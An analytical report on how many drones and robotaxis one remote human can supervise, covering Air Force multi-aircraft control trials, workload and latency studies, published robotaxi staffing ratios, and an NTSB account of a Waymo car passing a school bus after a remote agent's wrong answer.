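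Many of the 150 do not fly aircraft. Deptula said the real demand for people came from analysing the video. The number of analysts was fixed while the number of drones kept growing, so the Air Force was working on software that could, for example, detect a person leaving a building and alert an analyst. It was also fitting Reapers with a camera system that could send ten separate video feeds instead of one, with 30 or more planned. One such Reaper could do the surveillance work of ten without any pilot supervising a second aircraft, but analysts or software still had to watch the extra feeds.

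The launch crews are easier to remove. Normally, a small crew near the runway launches and lands the drone, and another crew in the United States flies it in between. In July 2023, student operators in New Mexico launched, flew and landed two Reapers in North Dakota entirely by satellite, using automatic take-off and landing. Removing the launch crew cuts the number of people per aircraft, although each remaining crew still flies only one.

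### One pilot, four Predators

The Air Force first tried having one pilot control several drones in 2005, when test pilots each controlled four Predators over southern Nevada with a system called Multi-Aircraft Control. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*, by Dumboski (2006), reports that the system entered service in March 2006 and flew its first mission in support of the war in Iraq. Pilots trained on real missions, first with one or two aircraft and then with three, and were due to reach four by January 2007.

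The system relied on most of the aircraft needing little attention. A pilot could attack a target with one Predator while the other three flew near stationary targets. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*, those three were on standby. This works as long as only one aircraft at a time needs the pilot's full attention. If each of four Predators independently needed it 10 percent of the time, two or more would need it at once about 5 percent of the time. If each needed it 20 percent of the time, the overlap would rise to about 18 percent.

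Each Predator kept its own sensor operator, so four aircraft needed five people at the controls instead of eight. Kenneth Gates, the unit's director of operations, said the system also helped because the squadron could have only a limited number of ground control stations, the cabins from which crews fly the drones, and crews could now fly more missions from each one.

The Air Force's acquisition deputy, Donald Hoffman, described a different division of labour at an industry symposium, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Once a drone had reached its station, he said, a sensor operator could handle simple work such as watching a site, and a pilot would take over if the mission called for an airstrike. At the time, the Air Force had one console, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which a pilot could handle four Predators. Under Hoffman's plan, the pilot would instead be on call,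 somewhat like a robotaxi assistant.

The scheme did not spread. In May 2009, more than three years after the system entered service, the Air Force's chief of staff, Norton Schwartz, said that the Air Force flew each Predator with one crew from one station. SatNews (2009), relaying a report in Air Force Times, quotes him calling this "a very Neanderthal way of operating" and saying that one crew could fly several. Two years later, a thesis at the Air Force's graduate school still described having one pilot control several aircraft as a proposal, with no formally defined way of operating.

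Automation also had to compete with other improvements to the aircraft. A former defence undersecretary, John Young, criticized the Air Force for not giving its Predators automatic landing, which he said led to crashes through human error. Schwartz denied that his service resisted automation. He said sensors should be installed first because soldiers on the ground were going through doors. A better camera helps those soldiers immediately, while software that frees a pilot's attention helps only if the pilot then takes on another aircraft.

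### How much work four aircraft would give a pilot

*Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (2011), a thesis by McGrogan and Schneider, examined how controlling several aircraft would affect the pilot. The two engineers used task lists and interviews with pilots to build a computer simulation of a Predator pilot's shift, which lasted two and a half to three hours and began and ended with a handover.

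The simulation scores each task from 0 to 7 for the demand it places on different mental resources. When tasks overlap, it adds their scores and a further penalty if they compete for the same resource. Two radio calls at once therefore score higher than a radio call during a glance at a map. Using feedback from pilots, McGrogan and Schneider set a threshold of 60, and a pilot's performance may suffer if the total stays above it.

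With one or two aircraft on quiet missions, the pilot's workload stayed below 25 for 91 percent of the time and never reached the limit. Overlaps increased rapidly once a third aircraft was added. With four, the pilot was over the limit 21 percent of the time, or about 38 minutes of a three-hour shift, even though nothing unusual was happening. When the simulation added events such as a strike, workload regularly passed 100, which McGrogan and Schneider called unmanageable. Much of the load came from communication, as it did for railway signallers and mine controllers.

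The simulation leaves out some ways a busy pilot might cope, such as postponing a routine check or asking a colleague to answer the radio, so it may exaggerate how often she would be overloaded. But it makes her job look easier than it is by assuming that the sensor operators, aircraft and communication links all work perfectly, except in a simulated emergency. It measures the work that reaches the pilot, not how well she does it. It could not reproduce problems that nobody notices, which caused most of the delay when Cummings and Mitchell had people supervise four simulated drones.

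McGrogan and Schneider also estimated how many pilots the Air Force would save, this time assuming that pilots could handle any workload. The estimated saving was 45 percent with two aircraft per pilot, 60 percent with three and 67 percent with four. The saving with two was less than half because pilots on active missions would still fly only one aircraft. The table applies these savings to an operation that starts with 100 pilots, 100 sensor operators and 100 coordinators. Under the Air Force's plan, each aircraft would keep its own sensor operator and coordinator.

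| Aircraft per pilot on quiet missions | Pilots | All three jobs | Saving in total crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | – |
| 2 | 55 | 255 | 15% |
| 3 | 40 | 240 | 20% |
| 4 | 33 | 233 | 22% |

Going from one aircraft to two per pilot achieves about two-thirds of the saving available at four, and the workload simulation suggests that pilots could manage two on quiet missions. The third and fourth aircraft add much less to the saving and overload the pilot. If pilots had only quiet missions, two aircraft each would be a sensible limit.

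The saving is even smaller as a share of all the people an orbit needs. Four orbits take about 600 people, of whom 16 are pilots if each pilot position takes four people to staff. Cutting those pilots by 67 percent would save about 11 people, or less than 2 percent of the total. If real rosters need twice as many pilots, the saving would still be under 4 percent.

Those few people still mattered to the Air Force, because pilots take a long time to train and it was short of them. Patrols by Predators and Reapers grew by 660 percent between 2004 and 2009, and McGrogan and Schneider wrote that staffing was rapidly becoming the limit on operations. *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a later report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the Air Force still had not met its staffing goals for drone pilots and sensor operators. It aimed to have enough of them by 2024 to allow breaks from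 combat operations, but it did not track its progress.

A pilot shortage is a reason to give each pilot more aircraft, but it also makes doing so safely harder. The prototype station for four Predators had a desk for a second pilot, where someone on call could take over one or more aircraft in an emergency. Keeping a reserve pilot at every such station would mean two pilots for four aircraft. Several stations could share a reserve, but two emergencies at once might then leave one station without help.

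### Two people, three Reapers

Special Operations Command returned to the idea with the Reaper. On 6 December 2023, a pilot and a sensor operator at Cannon flew three Reapers at once. Other crews launched and landed the aircraft from ordinary control stations and handed them over in the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Major Lindsay Scott, who is in charge of developing the command's autonomous capabilities, as saying that the two took control of each aircraft, moved the circuits the drones were flying, made a climb and a descent, and operated the cameras as on a typical surveillance mission.

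A single pilot had already controlled more than three aircraft in 2005. This comparison of the people at the controls shows that the advance is in the number of sensor operators.

| Arrangement | Aircraft | Pilots and sensor operators | Aircraft per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard crew | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Predator system of 2006 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Reaper demonstration of 2023 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The demonstration is the only one of the three with more aircraft than people, but it was the least demanding use of the aircraft. It lasted 30 minutes, with basic manoeuvres and no reported strike. One sensor operator can point three cameras in turn, but if a mission requires continuous watch on three buildings, she can watch only one properly. Giving each sensor operator more aircraft therefore depends on the kind of software Deptula described in 2010, which monitors a scene and raises an alert.

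Six days later, the same unit launched two small drones from a Reaper in flight and controlled them with an additional crew member. If the Reaper had its normal crew, three people were operating three aircraft. The additional crew member suggests that a new type of drone can add work even when it is launched from the same aircraft.

Under the command's plan, a single crew would first fly several Reapers, then several types of drone, from hand-launched ones upwards, and eventually whole formations from makeshift locations. The December flights used a new control system designed to work with different aircraft, so that crews would not need a separate station for each type. Scott said that demonstrations planned for the following summer would add autonomous behaviours and the transfer of control to troops on the ground. She said the system was complex and took extensive planning to test.

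The Air Force has also tried to use fewer people by cutting the crew of each aircraft. In 2015, its top intelligence officer, Robert Otto, wanted one person to do the work of both the pilot and the sensor operator, a proposal that The World said raised questions of accuracy. It would raise the number of aircraft per person from 0.5 to 1 without anyone supervising two. But that person would have to steer, watch the video and fire the weapons, which leaves less attention for a second aircraft.

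### Six drones in a simulator

People have supervised more drones at once in simulations than in Air Force service, and the gap was still wide in 2012. Bray-Miners and colleagues concluded that year that researchers had not yet achieved one operator for several vehicles in military use, and that in most situations a single vehicle still needed several people. The four-Predator system does not really contradict this, since it too needed more people than aircraft. Bray-Miners and colleagues also found that automation and displays that use more than one sense can relieve some of the extra workload, and they recommended more research with real vehicles and with mixed types.

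In a later experiment, one person could handle six drones when the work consisted of checking photographs for targets. Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, had 30 volunteers, average age 23, each supervise six simulated aircraft on reconnaissance and strike missions. The drones flew their routes by themselves. When one entered a mission zone, its panel changed colour, and the participant had to click one button if a photograph contained a target and another if it did not. The drone soon left the zone, and answers after that did not count. Each participant faced 170 of these decisions.

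Lim and colleagues compared an ordinary control station with one that helped the participant choose which drone to deal with next. The improved station showed the remaining time on each drone's panel, turned the time bar red at five seconds or less, and recommended a drone. The order matters because a wrong choice can lose two tasks instead of one. Suppose each task takes three seconds. If two drones have two and four seconds left, a participant who starts with the more urgent one will lose both tasks, but she can complete one by starting with the other. If the drones have four and seven seconds left, she can complete both tasks, but only if she starts with the more urgent one. The software based its recommendation on each drone's remaining time, the average time a task took and the direction of the participant's gaze.

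Participants completed 97.3 percent of tasks with the improved station and 95.4 percent with the ordinary one, so they missed about five tasks instead of eight. The proportion they got right rose from 88.4 to 90.4 percent, and measurements of their pupils and gaze suggested a lower workload.

Every participant supervised six drones, so the study does not show how many one person can handle. With the ordinary station they already completed over 95 percent of the tasks, so they might have managed more drones. But the tasks were unusually well suited to supervising many drones at once. The drones never needed steering, the software announced every task, each decision took seconds and had two possible answers, and nobody called on the radio. A Predator pilot on a quiet patrol may have fewer decisions to make, but each can involve several people and take far longer.

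### Civil drones and the one-pilot rule

In the United States, a person may not act as pilot in command of more than one small civil drone at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to *BAA004 TempestDroneworx New Air Traffic Control*, a paper on managing small-drone traffic. The same limit applies to visual observers, who help the pilot keep the drone in sight, so a company cannot have one observer watch several pilots' drones at once without a waiver.

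The limit matters most to a business that makes many short flights. Suppose a delivery drone takes 15 minutes to fly to a customer and back. A pilot limited to one drone can make at most four deliveries an hour, even if she has little to do during each flight. With a waiver for ten drones, she could oversee 40. The company's pilot cost per delivery would fall by 90 percent if the drones rarely needed help and the company did not have to add other staff to keep the flights safe.

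Operators of drone light shows already fly many aircraft together. According to the paper, the software treats all the drones as the same model and uses a simulation of the whole swarm to program each drone's flight in advance. Computers also keep the drones apart far more precisely than people could, and giving every drone its own pilot would be dangerous, according to the paper.

In a light show with 500 drones and one pilot, the pilot supervises a single programme that sets every drone's movements before take-off. Ten delivery drones with different destinations may be harder to supervise, because each can meet its own obstacle, bad weather or blocked landing spot. The ratio of aircraft to pilots is therefore a poor measure of progress unless the drones being compared do similar work.

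## How does remote driving differ from remote assistance, and what does delay do to each?

A delivery drone that finds its landing spot blocked needs a person to either fly it down or tell it where else to land. Companies that run self-driving cars face the same choice. In remote driving, a distant person steers, accelerates and brakes in real time and is responsible for doing so safely. In remote assistance, she answers a question or suggests a path while the car keeps driving itself. The choice affects how long each case occupies her and how much a delay in her signals matters.

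### One blocked lane, handled twice

Suppose a robotaxi has stopped behind a van that is unloading in its lane, and it has to cross into the oncoming lane to get past.

A remote driver connects to the car and spends 20 seconds studying the scene, 30 waiting for a gap in the traffic, 15 steering round the van and 10 handing the car back to its software. She cannot help another car during those 75 seconds, because this one moves only while she is driving it.

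A remote assistant needs the same 20 seconds to understand the scene. She then spends five seconds choosing a path round the van and takes the next request while the car waits for a gap by itself. If the oncoming traffic lasts five minutes instead of 30 seconds, the remote driver is busy for almost six minutes, but the assistant is still busy for only 25 seconds.

If each car runs for 20 minutes between such cases, fan-out is 17 for the remote driver and 49 for the assistant. The remote driver can help several cars, but only one at a time.

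Motional's reply to Senator Markey describes a similar case. When a car finds its pickup area blocked, it stops and sends a proposed plan to the agent, who can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row. The car carries out the manoeuvre only if it detects no danger at that moment.

Remote assistance works only if the software can drive the path the assistant suggests. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) describes a car that is allowed to drive itself only on motorways and gets stuck behind an accident. An assistant could not solve this problem, so a remote driver has to take the car off at the next exit, drive the detour and bring it back to the motorway. If the detour takes ten minutes, the remote driver's fan-out is 3.

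Some companies, such as Vay in Germany, sell one-to-one remote driving as a service. It can save labour even though each remote driver drives only one car at a time. Suppose a remote driver takes ten minutes to deliver a rental car and ten to collect it, and the customer drives it for two hours in between. One remote driver could then handle three rentals an hour and keep six cars with customers.

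### Where half a second goes

A remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and the car carries out her commands a moment after she gives them. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured both delays on a research car in Luxembourg. They put motion sensors on the steering wheels in the car and at the remote station, a small light in front of the car's camera, and a light detector on the remote driver's screen.

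The delays added up to about 500 milliseconds (ms). The table shows how long each step took and how far a car would travel during it at 50 kilometres an hour.

| Step | Delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Camera captures the scene | 120 ms | 1.7 m |
| Car's computer prepares the video | 39 ms | 0.5 m |
| Network carries the video | 15 ms | 0.2 m |
| Remote station processes and displays it | 19 ms | 0.3 m |
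| Station and car process the steering command | 25 ms | 0.3 m |
| Network carries the command | 10 ms | 0.1 m |
| Car's steering responds | 270 ms | 3.8 m |
| Total | about 500 ms | 6.9 m |

The driver also needs time to react to the display before she sends a command. If she takes one second, the car travels another 14 metres, as it would with a driver on board.

The network accounts for only about 5 percent of the total delay, so a faster one helps little. The median delay was 516 ms on 4G and 498 ms on 5G. Better cameras and steering motors would help more, although Provost and colleagues estimated the delay from those two steps by subtracting the other steps from the total, rather than measuring it directly. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) also found that equipment accounted for most of the delay. In that study, video took 150 to 160 ms to get from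 camera to screen, and the network added 2 to 20 ms.

Provost and colleagues' car was parked, however, and a moving car can lose a good connection. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite American measurements that averaged 82 ms on 4G in city driving, and others that reached 358 ms. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 4.2 metres in 300 ms, roughly its own length. Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, measured mobile networks while driving in Germany and concluded that remote driving is possible in principle, but that the connection varies too much to rely on at all times.

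### What delay does to a remote driver

Delay lengthens the distance a car needs to stop. If a driver takes one second to react and brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour stops in 30 metres. With an extra half second of delay, the car would have to travel at 43 kilometres an hour to stop in the same distance. Neumeier developed software that suggests such speed reductions based on the delay, the car ahead and the curves in the road.

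Slowing down compensates less fully for the effect of delay on steering. A remote driver sees late both that the car is drifting and how it responds to her correction, so she may turn the wheel too far and then have to correct in the other direction.

Neumeier and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 28 licensed drivers in a simulator. The drivers went round pylons, along a winding road and into a parking space, doing each task with no added delay, a small delay and a large one. The small delay totalled 367 ms, including 67 ms from the simulator itself. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues give the added delays as 150 and 300 ms, which would match this total if those figures cover only one direction. The table shows the median results.

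| Measure | No added delay | Small delay | Large delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed round the pylons | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Speed on the winding road | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Speed while parking | 4.3 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 4.0 km/h |
| Overall workload score | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13 |

With the large delay, people weaved significantly more on both driving courses, even though they drove more slowly, and they left their lane more often among the pylons. Parking performance did not differ significantly between delays. On the winding road, people drove about as well with the small delay as with none, but their workload was already higher.

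Neumeier concluded that a round-trip delay below 300 ms is good enough for skilled, trained operators. This is more a judgement than a measurement, because his participants were not trained operators and he tested no steady delay between 67 and 367 ms. Other limits rest on even less direct evidence. Provost and colleagues cite a study of multiplayer video games, which found that performance declined from 100 ms and became unacceptable beyond 500 ms.

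The participants also drove a longer route on which the delay changed from one stretch to the next. Their workload score there was 10, between the scores for the small and large steady delays. Earlier research had found steady delay easier to cope with, but Neumeier could not confirm this. He had to compare the long route with the winding road, which had a different layout and lower speeds, and his thesis is inconsistent about which steady delay differed significantly from the varying one.

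Newer experiments also found the first clear effects of delay at a few hundred milliseconds. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving a small robot slowed down as delay grew, and the first significant drop in speed came between 200 and 300 ms. The reported statistics imply only ten participants. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), a simulated vehicle strayed further from its lane as video delay increased. Delaying the commands as well made the vehicle less stable and ended more runs early.

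Trautmannsheimer and colleagues found smaller effects on driving. They had 25 people remotely drive a simulated car past hazards such as a rolling box, passengers getting off a bus and a faulty railway crossing. Adding 100 or 300 ms of delay put more strain on the drivers but changed their performance only modestly. With 300 ms added and reasonably good video, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best case. With poor video, the researchers could not show that it stayed that close.

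But even in the best case, the delay was 413 ms. The experiment therefore measured the effect of making a long delay longer, and the participants may have been driving cautiously before the researchers added any delay.

Video quality can rule out remote driving even when the delay is short. In a survey by Neumeier, 70 people rated clips of real roads at different levels of compression. For a rainy night in the suburbs and a rainy motorway at dawn or dusk, they judged even the best version not good enough to drive by. A remote assistant sees the same poor video but can take longer to study it if the car is safely stopped.

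Software can reduce some of the steering errors that delay causes. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), a small test vehicle travelled at 1.2 metres a second with a 500 ms delay. On a banked road, an unassisted operator let one wheel cross the edge of the lane by 15 centimetres. With automatic steering corrections, errors still grew with speed and delay but were much smaller.

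### Delay when the car does the driving

Robotaxi companies usually report delay in one direction only. This table combines the figures from the companies' letters and from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Markey's office on his inquiry.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, centres in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | – |
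| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the centre, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

These figures may not measure the same thing. Waymo defines its delay as the time needed to transmit a piece of information, but the senator's report does not specify whether every company's figure includes the time taken by the camera and the screen. Motional's delay towards the centre could be longer because it covers the video, which takes more time to process and send than a short reply.

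Waymo argues in its letter that delay matters much less for remote assistance than for remote driving. With remote assistance, the car still drives itself and checks any advice against what is happening when the advice arrives. In one of the company's examples, a car did not take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo also argues that the route a signal takes through the network affects delay more than distance does. Its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay.

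The senator's office replies that Waymo's figures undermine this, because the delay is two-thirds longer from its centres abroad than from its US centres. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and points out that neither research nor any federal standard has established a limit for remote assistance, so each company sets its own. It also argues that cars must depend on timely help if they pull over when the connection fails.

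Waymo has the better argument about delay itself. The round trip to a centre abroad takes 200 ms longer than to an American one, and a cyclist riding at 20 kilometres an hour covers about a metre in that time. If the assistant takes five seconds to answer, the cyclist covers 28 metres. The assistant's answer will be out of date wherever she sits, so the car has to check it anyway. The 300 ms limit comes from Neumeier's research on remote driving, where a person corrects the steering continuously. It applies to the round trip, so it is not directly comparable with the companies' one-way delays.

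The office is right, though, that nobody has established a safe limit. A long delay could still matter if an assistant has to guide a car through several steps, or if someone nearby is in danger and the car cannot move without the assistant's answer. Waymo instructs its agents to escalate a case when the delay becomes significant, and its cars look for a safe place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection.

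The most serious example in the office's report comes from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. According to the report, the board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The office asks whether the assistant was looking at outdated video, but the finding it cites does not establish that.

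Even without delay, the case shows a weakness in the claim that the car will reject bad advice. A car can detect a cyclist in its way, but it asks for help when it is unsure how to interpret a scene, and it may then be unable to tell whether the answer is right.

### Between advice and control

Some systems let a person move a car directly, but only at very low speed. Waymo has a tool for cars stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at two miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get it out of traffic. At that speed, the car moves about 45 centimetres in half a second. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

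Tesla's operators have more control. Tesla's letter lists commands for moving a car slightly forwards or backwards, changing its destination and restarting its systems. If everything else fails, an operator can drive the car herself. She can take over only when the car is moving at two miles an hour or less, and she can drive it at up to ten miles an hour. Before she takes over, the system checks the quality of the connection and the condition of the car.

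In half a second, a car travels 2.2 metres at 16 kilometres an hour (10 miles an hour) and 6.9 metres at 50. Researchers have found remote driving manageable at roughly the lower speed. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) tested the car that Provost and colleagues later used. Video took 202 ms to reach the operator, which the researchers considered safe below 20 kilometres an hour (about 12 miles an hour). *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025), by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology, found that simulating the car's motion for the remote driver brought no measurable benefit at low speed, so an operator may not need to feel the car move.

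Tesla's speed limit is therefore a sensible precaution, but the company did not tell the senator how long its delay is. The omission matters more for Tesla than for its competitors, because only Tesla, among the seven companies, lets its operators steer a car themselves.

Tesla says that direct control lets an operator move a car without waiting for a first responder or an employee to reach it. Driving a stranded car 200 metres to a side street at ten miles an hour takes 45 seconds. That keeps the operator busy longer than answering a question would, but it could save a field worker a trip across the city.

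## How many robotaxis does one remote worker support?

Published figures range from three robotaxis per remote worker to about 43. The Chinese company WeRide has one remote worker for every three cars in Saudi Arabia, the lowest figure, and one for every 40 in China, the second highest.

### The published ratios

In 2024, WeRide had one remote assistant for every ten vehicles. On an earnings call in March, WeRide (2026) reported one for every 40, and its chief executive, Tony Han, said the change was "making labor cost marginal". He was describing its operations in China, where it had more than 800 commercial and test robotaxis. At that ratio, the fleet would need about 20 people on duty. Han did not say whether the 40 included parked cars.

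The starting point is also uncertain. According to Barchart's *WeRide Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, finance chief Jennifer Li said in May that the ratio had risen from between 10 and 20 cars per person, so it may have quadrupled or only doubled.

The Saudi figure comes from the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen (2026), which gives no reason for it. A new service has few cars, and somebody has to be on duty even if there are only three. The company or the authorities may also want closer supervision at first. Small markets like this can add a lot to the total number of staff. If WeRide ran 60 cars somewhere at three per person, it would need 20 people for them, as many as for its 800 cars in China. Together, the two fleets would average about 21 cars per person.

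Elektroniktidningen reported in the spring of 2026 that Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, had 20 vehicles per person. By September, the company had raised the ratio to 30, according to Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026) ("Is Tesla the saviour of robotaxis?"). Huxiu, a Chinese business site, says the higher ratio is one reason Pony.ai breaks even on each vehicle in Shenzhen and Guangzhou. It adds that breaking even on each vehicle does not make a robotaxi company profitable, because research, computing and expansion cost so much.

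Waymo kept such numbers confidential until February 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. Even then, it did not publish a ratio. The newsletter AV Market Strategist calculated the ratio of 43, and Futurism got "41 or so" from the same fleet and staffing numbers.

| When | Company | Vehicles per remote worker | Where the figure comes from |
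|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | WeRide | 10 (or 10 to 20) | WeRide; the range is from Barchart |
| February 2026 | Waymo | 43 | A newsletter's division, reported by Elektroniktidningen |
| March 2026 | WeRide, China | 40 | WeRide |
| Spring 2026 | WeRide, Saudi Arabia | 3 | Elektroniktidningen |
| Spring 2026 | Pony.ai | 20 | Elektroniktidningen |
| September 2026 | Pony.ai | 30 | Huxiu |

Each further increase in the number of cars per remote worker saves less labour. WeRide's cars in China averaged 15 trips a day over the six months before the March call. If the company staffs each remote position around the clock, ten cars per person means 9.6 minutes of remote labour per trip. At 40 cars, it is 2.4 minutes, and at 80 it would be 1.2. Going from 10 to 40 saves about seven minutes per trip, but going from 40 to 80 would save just over one. An operator already at 40 therefore has much less to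 gain from taking on the risks of assigning more cars to each person.

### What Waymo's 43 leaves out

In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo lists operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, but the same letter contains both numbers needed to calculate the ratio of 43. Waymo therefore probably uses a different ratio to plan its staffing.

The figure of 43 vehicles per agent would be a poor one for planning, partly because the 70 agents include the American team that handles collisions and the police. Waymo does not say how large this team is, but only about half of all its agents work in the United States, so the team probably has at most 35 people on duty. Each of the other agents would then have between 43 and 86 vehicles, depending on the team's size.

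The 43 includes parked cars, but we can roughly estimate how many cars are moving from the 340 miles the fleet drives for each hour an agent works. If a robotaxi averages 20 miles an hour, including stops at traffic lights, 17 cars are moving for each agent on duty. The figure would be 23 at 15 miles an hour and 14 at 25. If WeRide's 40 includes only cars in service, Waymo's comparable figure could be less than half of WeRide's. If the 40 includes every car, the two companies are about level.

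The fleet has also grown since February. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reported more than 3,800 vehicles in September, and Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, reported 4,000 to 4,500 in October. If 70 agents were still on duty in October, there would be 57 to 64 vehicles for each, but Waymo has probably added agents as it entered new cities.

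Waymo has 70 remote agents on duty at a time, though Jalopnik gave that as the total it employs. At four employees per position, the company needs about 280. According to the article, each depot has about 70 workers, who park, charge and clean the cars, so a single depot may have as many staff as Waymo has remote agents on duty worldwide. Doubling the number of cars per agent would not remove any of the depot jobs.

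### How much help could 70 agents give?

Futurism took the ratio as support for Waymo's claim that its software is in control the vast majority of the time. The software does drive the car, but the ratio is a poor measure of how often the software gets help.

With 70 agents on duty at all times, Waymo has 11,760 agent-hours a week. It provides 400,000 rides a week, or 34 per agent-hour, so agents have an average of at most 1.8 minutes for each ride. This includes everything they do, from answering a car's request to dealing with a collision. The table shows how many requests per ride they could answer in that time.

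| Agent's time per answered request | Answers per ride if agents were always busy | Answers per ride if agents were busy 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 30 seconds | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 minutes | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The first column of answers is an upper limit because it assumes that agents are never idle. A pool that busy would have a long queue and nobody to spare for surges such as those during the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan, when many cars needed help at once. But even agents who are idle 70 percent of the time could answer a half-minute request on every ride. Waymo's numbers would look the same if its cars needed an answer on only one ride in a hundred and the company kept a large reserve, so we cannot tell from the ratio which is true.

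### From request to answer

A Waymo car sends a request to a remote agent when a situation is ambiguous and more context might be useful, even if its software could confidently proceed without help. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether someone is still in the car or whether the car is clean. Others are for a suggested path around an obstacle.

The request then goes to an agent in the pool with the right certification, though the car usually resolves the problem on its own before the agent answers. Waymo's average response time is measured in seconds and includes both the transmission delay and the time the agent spends thinking.

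A collision could occupy a remote agent for as long as dozens of ordinary requests, which is a good reason to give collisions to a separate team. In a case described by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit a student, who had minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the curb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

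Waymo decides how many agents it needs by tracking requests by city and time of day and combining them with projections of trips and mileage. It says requests grow more slowly than miles because software improvements have materially reduced the number of requests per mile. Typical shifts overlap by an hour, running from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. If one centre has an outage, the system automatically reassigns its work to another.

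A company can also adjust the number of cars to suit the staff available. Zoox told the senator that it monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are. When they have too much to do, it can call in more people, move sessions to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis available. The last option protects response times but means fewer rides. The number of cars per person can therefore fall during a difficult hour, even if the ratio the company reports stays the same.

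### What would the number of requests show?

All seven companies withheld the rates at which their cars request help. Senator Markey's office, like Missy Cummings, thinks these rates would show how autonomous the cars are. It argues that cars that often need guidance still rely heavily on people, even if nobody steers them remotely.

Waymo replies that the raw number of requests "is not material" to understanding how well its system performs. The argument has some merit, because a cautious company could look worse than a careless one. Suppose one company's cars send 100 requests per thousand miles but use only five answers, while another's send ten and use eight. The first company's cars send ten times as many requests but depend less on people. The second company's cars may also fail to ask for help when they should.

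But the senator had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. That figure would separate the five useful answers from the other 95 requests, so Waymo's objection to the raw count does not apply to it. Waymo withheld it as a trade secret, arguing that competitors could learn about its engineering progress and growth plans. That may be true, but Waymo could still give the figure to a regulator in confidence.

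The few figures that companies release are hard to interpret without the total number of remote interactions. Motional said in its reply that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now, and credited the drop to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding the obstacles. If all other requests stayed equally frequent, the total would have fallen by 89 percent. But the total could also have stayed the same if other requests became about nine times as common.

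Wang Haojun of Pony.ai, quoted by the investment news site Longport, says that counting interventions no longer makes sense once there is no driver on board. He recommends watching the scale of operations and the remote assistance ratio instead. The ratio matters for costs, but it is a weaker measure of the technology than the number of answers the cars need per mile. A company can raise the ratio immediately by halving its remote staff and letting the cars wait longer. To reduce the number of answers needed per mile, it has to improve the software or keep the cars out of difficult places.

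To judge the technology, an outsider would need to know how many answers the cars used per thousand miles, how long agents spent on them and how long the cars waited. The first two figures would show how much work each car creates, and the third would show whether there are enough agents to do it. Error rates would matter too, since fast answers can be wrong.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

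Shortly before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car coming the other way with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires.

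Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance request with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. No crash occurred. The account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

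The senator's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated video, but neither explanation fits well. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents with foreign licences are in the Philippines. The bus kept its stop arms out throughout, so video delayed by a fraction of a second would still have shown them. The published account does not rule out a frozen or unclear picture, or an agent who looked too quickly.

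Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, which can conflict when a second look takes longer than quickly answering "no". Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires more training before the agent can return. This may prevent the agent from repeating the mistake, but it doesn't help the car that already received the wrong answer.

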